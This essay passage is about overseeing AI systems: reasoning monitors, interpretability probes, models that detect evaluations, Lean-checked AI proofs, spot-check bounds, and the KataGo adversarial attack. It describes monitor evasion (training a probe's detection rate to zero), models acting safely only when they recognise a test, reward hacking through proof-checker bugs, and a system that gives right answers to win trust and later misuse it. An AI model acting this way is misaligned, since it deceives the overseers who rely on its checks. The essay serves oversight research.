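Written reasoning was still useful evidence. OpenAI says its system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. Even when the text doesn't perfectly match the computation, it may be enough to catch a plan that agents have to write about at length.

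### What safety assessments rest on

Behavioural tests are hard to interpret if a model can detect that it is being tested. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks companies report. Evidence from a model's internals could help with both problems.

Henry describes a case from Anthropic's 2025 safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers gave the model 100 scenarios designed to elicit a harmful action. It never took the action, but over 80% of its responses expressed suspicion that the scenario was a test. The researchers then looked for directions in its activations that might represent this suspicion, for example by comparing those for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

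When researchers steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. It took the harmful action in 0 to 5% of cases in most settings, and in up to 8 or 9% with some of the directions. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so the original score of zero depended partly on the model recognising the test. That doesn't prove the model was hiding a harmful aim. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The previous model had acted harmfully in about 11% of cases without any steering.

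This is a good use of internal evidence because it shows how far a behavioural test can be trusted. However, it relied on researchers guessing which concept to look for, and it gave no estimate of what else might affect the model's behaviour.

In 2026, outside evaluators seem to have relied more on text than on activations. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR raw written reasoning and other non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to Henry, neither METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face incident nor OpenAI's report contains the word "activation" or "interpretability". METR could not query the main model involved in the incident.

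Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives four reasons for believing that its models have no severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. None of the report's eight main claims is that researchers have ruled out a harmful aim by reading a model's internals. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the overall rating for this kind of risk rose from "very low" to "low".

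METR reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

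The review was fairly lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the review's conclusions did not change.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR considered whether Claude Opus 4 reasoned in misaligned ways that the evaluations would miss, and judged this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly about how sensitive its alignment assessment was, because models may notice when they are being tested.

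Limited capability is a reasonable basis for calling a current model low-risk, but it becomes a weaker one as models become more capable. To keep the same rating, a developer will eventually need stronger safeguards or better evidence about the model's aims. Reading the model's internals is an obvious way to look for that evidence.

### A certificate or one check among several

Researchers disagree about how much to expect from interpretability. The hopeful ones think it could eventually establish that a system has no harmful aim. They can point out that behaviour alone will never distinguish two systems that have acted identically so far, while a network is a finite object that researchers can copy, inspect and alter as often as they like. Henry adds that a model has to represent a concept to act on it or avoid it, and researchers can at least sometimes read that representation without the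 model's cooperation.

Supporters can also argue that the work involved is becoming less of an obstacle. Du and Chung's AI agents recovered most of the main findings about plans in a Sokoban network. Goodfire, an interpretability company, claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Its evidence is preliminary, since it has not begun full audits at that scale and its largest example is a hand-picked part of one model. Someone who understood most neurons would also still need to find out what the rest do and how they all work together.

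The more cautious view is that interpretability will be one partial check among several. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Henry quotes, calls it "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy". He argues that it is worth having even if it misses a lot, as long as it detects something and its mistakes are not closely correlated with those of other checks.

Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of harmful systems and a probe misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, only 10% get past both. But if the probe misses every system that the tests miss, 20% still get through and the probe adds nothing. A probe that reads activations may fail in different ways from a monitor that reads text, so even a fairly inaccurate probe could be valuable.

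The cautious side currently has more evidence. Nanda's team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over many steps in complex environments, which are the systems overseers worry about most. Henry also cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. They needed access to the probe or control over the model's training, but a developer who trains a model against a probe might have the same effect by accident. A certificate would also need to pass the discovery and coverage tests. The game studies are weakest on those tests, even though their networks are much simpler than a frontier language model.

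Reading a system's internals is a partial check, and an overseer can't tell how much protection it adds without knowing how often it fails. Developers can estimate the failure rate by training harmful aims into some models and asking a separate team to find them, with harmless models mixed in to measure false alarms. The estimate may be too optimistic if a planted aim is easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training.

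## Checking results without following how they were reached

An overseer can check some answers without knowing how they were produced, for example by replaying a Sokoban solution. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems, and mathematicians accepted some of the results before anyone understood them.

### A counterexample that fits in one post

The Jacobian conjecture is about *polynomial maps*, which turn the coordinates of one point into those of another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around a point. The conjecture held that if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first.

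In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample on X, crediting Anthropic's AI model Fable. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reprints the post. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can try it on the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). For the second of these, xy is −3/2, and the three coordinates come to

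- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The other two points also land on (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. The only other check is that the determinant is constant, which takes more algebra but no ingenuity. Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* reports that it is −2 everywhere and that the two-dimensional version of the conjecture is still open.

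The mathematician Terence Tao called the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Tao's post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), explains it for human readers, which is a separate task from checking it. Checking the arithmetic is enough to refute the conjecture, but it doesn't show where the formula came from.

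### A counterexample too large to write down

A *polytope* is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. Its *diameter* is the number of edges on the shortest route between its two most distant corners. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that the diameter can't grow faster than some fixed power of the number of sides and dimensions. The conjecture mattered because the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, moves from corner to corner along the edges.

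Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the conjecture. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof by one of its internal models.

The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is a 57-page argument that counterexamples exist. Nobody can check one of these counterexamples by plugging in numbers. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts repeats an AI model's statement that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, so even one of its corners would have too many coordinates to write down.

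OpenAI also supplied a version for Lean, a *proof assistant*. Theorems and proofs in Lean are written in a formal language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A presentation titled *Lean* says that users need to trust only the kernel. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it came from a mathematician, a flat search or a network that nobody can interpret.

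Huiberts, who researches the simplex method, believed the result because of the Lean certificate, without looking at the proof. Kalai reports that another expert, Jesús De Loera, was planning an online seminar to study it. Experts could therefore rely on the theorem within days, before they understood the proof.

Checking a proof was separate from understanding it even before AI systems wrote proofs. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. Slides from Lean (2026) describe the team as verifying and simplifying the proof without fully understanding it.

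### Is it the theorem that was announced?

Lean can check that a proof proves the formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what they think it means.

The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

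That mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can be proved. If someone had accidentally restricted Fermat's Last Theorem to n = 4, a case Fermat proved himself, Lean would accept a correct proof even though it covered only that case.

Gaps like this are common. OpenAI had released Lean code with 290 of its results by early November, and according to Xena, the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. Sometimes the statement is too long to check easily. A reader would have to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what Lean has proved about the classification of finite simple groups, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a library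 of AI-written Lean proofs, carries a warning that people still need to verify that its formal statements match the original ones.

The Yang–Mills proof received the most careful examination of this kind. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether it is well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that it is. Five experts examined the proof before its release. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that they hoped to publish the Lean version first and 1,147 other pages later.

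The committee concentrated on whether the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in its November 25 statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether it proves the announced theorem. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a fault that proof checkers are not designed to detect.

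This is a good division of labour for oversight. People read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof, and the kernel checks the proof. But the kernel has to reject every invalid proof a capable system submits. Lean has had at least one *soundness bug*, a fault that could let an invalid proof through, and rewarding a system for accepted proofs also rewards it for exploiting any such bug it finds.

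A Lean proof is a program, so checking it means running it. The Xena post describes a check of Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, made at Anthropic's request. Its author ran the proof in an isolated environment because AI-written code could in theory delete files. The check ran out of memory on the author's own computer and needed a machine with 96 processor cores.

### Two kinds of error in every check

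Most claims don't come with a formal proof, but a person may still be able to check parts of them. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when such checks justify accepting a claim from an AI system whose reasoning the person can't see. The paper calls this "verifiability without transparency".

Suppose a system gives a table C as the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B. Multiplying A and B by hand to check C would take too long. A person can instead pick a random list r of zeros and ones, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare that with C times r. If C is wrong, the two results will differ at least half the time, however the system produced C, as long as it gave C before the person picked r.

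Each round of checking has two possible errors. A false claim may pass a check that the person carries out correctly, with a probability of at most q. The person may also carry out the check incorrectly, with a probability of at most 1 − c. In the worst case a false claim passes every bungled check, so its chance of surviving a round is at most

1 − c(1 − q)

If q is 0.5 and the person gets 98% of checks right, this comes to 1 − 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.51. The bound for several rounds is the product of the bounds for each round. The table assumes that the person accepts the claim only if it passes every check, and that the system always answers adequately when its claim is true.

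| Number of checks | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 51% | at least 98% |
| 5 | at most 3.5% | at least 90% |
| 10 | at most 0.12% | at least 82% |
| 20 | less than 0.001% | at least 67% |

More checks catch more false claims, but they also reject more true ones, as grading a long solution step by step does.

Zhang and colleagues compare five quick checks with one full multiplication that takes the same total effort. With the quick checks, a false claim had at most a 3.3% chance of acceptance, and a true claim had at least a 91% chance. With the full multiplication, these figures were 6.2% and 94%, which missed their target of at most 5% for false claims. The comparison depends on how demanding they assumed each job to be. When they halved the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, it met their targets for both false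 and true claims.

Random checks work well here because any error in C is likely to show up. As in debate, they work badly when one faulty part out of many can make the whole claim false. If a clash breaks only one of a conference schedule's 200 requirements, it would take about 600 perfect random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, three times as many as checking every requirement once.

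Somebody also has to establish q, and it must hold for any answers the system might give, including deliberately misleading ones. For multiplication, q can be derived mathematically. For most questions people ask AI systems, nobody knows q, and Zhang and colleagues exclude statements that have no definite truth value. They also ran simulations in which a second language model checked answers to hard exam questions. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

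### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

An overseer can test a chess move by playing the game on from that position. If every line of play soon ends in checkmate, the test is as good as a proof. Otherwise, it shows only how well the move does against the available opponents.

Few systems had a better record of results than KataGo, a Go program trained much like AlphaZero. It had beaten another program that won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) reports that this opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

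The attacking program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and used that copy's network in its own search to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's weights, and its training used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues found two weaknesses in KataGo. The first let an attacker make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, which completely blocked the attack and left KataGo about as strong as before.

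Researchers repeated the training against the defended version of KataGo, which produced a different attack. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won all 1,048 games when the defended version played without search, and 95.7% of games when that version ran 4,096 simulations per move. Against the original KataGo with 10 million simulations per move, it still won 72%. KataGo's value function evidently evaluated these positions so inaccurately that even 10 million simulations often failed to correct the error.

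The attacker is weak enough at Go that amateurs can beat it, but it beats superhuman programs by provoking one kind of blunder. Human experts learned the method and, without a computer's help, used it to consistently beat several of these programs.

Training KataGo to resist the ring attack worked less well than the rule about passing. Versions trained against the attack still had the underlying weakness, so developers who knew exactly what was wrong could not easily remove it through training.

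KataGo had a large weakness that didn't show up in its excellent average results. It learned from games against itself, which presumably did little to train it to evaluate such rings correctly, and its usual opponents didn't build them either. The final score correctly recorded each loss to the attack, so the check on any single game still works, but the inference from thousands of wins to the next game failed. Lean proofs don't require that inference, because the kernel checks each one separately.

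The attack also supports testing by results. The researchers found the weakness by training a second system to look for it, without interpreting KataGo's network. Overseers could do the same with other systems, although failing to find an attack would not prove that none exists.

### Tasks with no quick check

These methods need a clear standard of success and a way to apply it before a wrong answer does damage. Many of the tasks people most want help with have neither.

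Engineers can check the cost estimates in a city's transit plan and simulate its traffic, for example, but it may take 30 years to find out whether the plan was good. Even then, nobody will be able to compare the outcome with that of the same city under a different plan. Early results are a poor substitute, because a system that learns to maximise passengers in the first year may neglect maintenance.

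Advice is similarly hard to check. Someone who takes a job on an AI system's recommendation never finds out how the alternative would have gone, and good advice can turn out badly through bad luck. They can look up the salary and the contract terms, but the recommendation also depends on how the system weighed them, and there may be no correct weighting to compare it with.

If an action can't be undone, checking the result afterwards is too late. A Sokoban player can try a push in a simulator before making it. But there may be no good enough simulator for a system that deletes records, releases an organism or moves money abroad. Developers can sometimes make such actions reversible, for instance by keeping backups or delaying a payment, and that may improve safety more than predicting the results better.

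### Right answers from a system with the wrong aim

Whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't depend on where the proof came from, so acceptance reveals little about the system that wrote it. Lean's kernel would accept the same proof from a system that aims to help mathematicians and from one that aims to win their trust and misuse it later.

One reply is that a system's aims matter less if people use only answers they have checked. This argument is strong for a system that only produces proofs, but weaker for one that writes software, even if every program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. For example, a hospital might specify that a scheduling program must never book two operations in the same room at the same time. The program could meet that requirement and still send patient records to an outsider if the specification didn't mention records.

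A long run of correct answers is also mainly evidence of how a system behaves when someone checks its work, and the system may behave differently when it doesn't expect a check. Developers who give a system unchecked work because of that record are making the same kind of inference that failed with KataGo.
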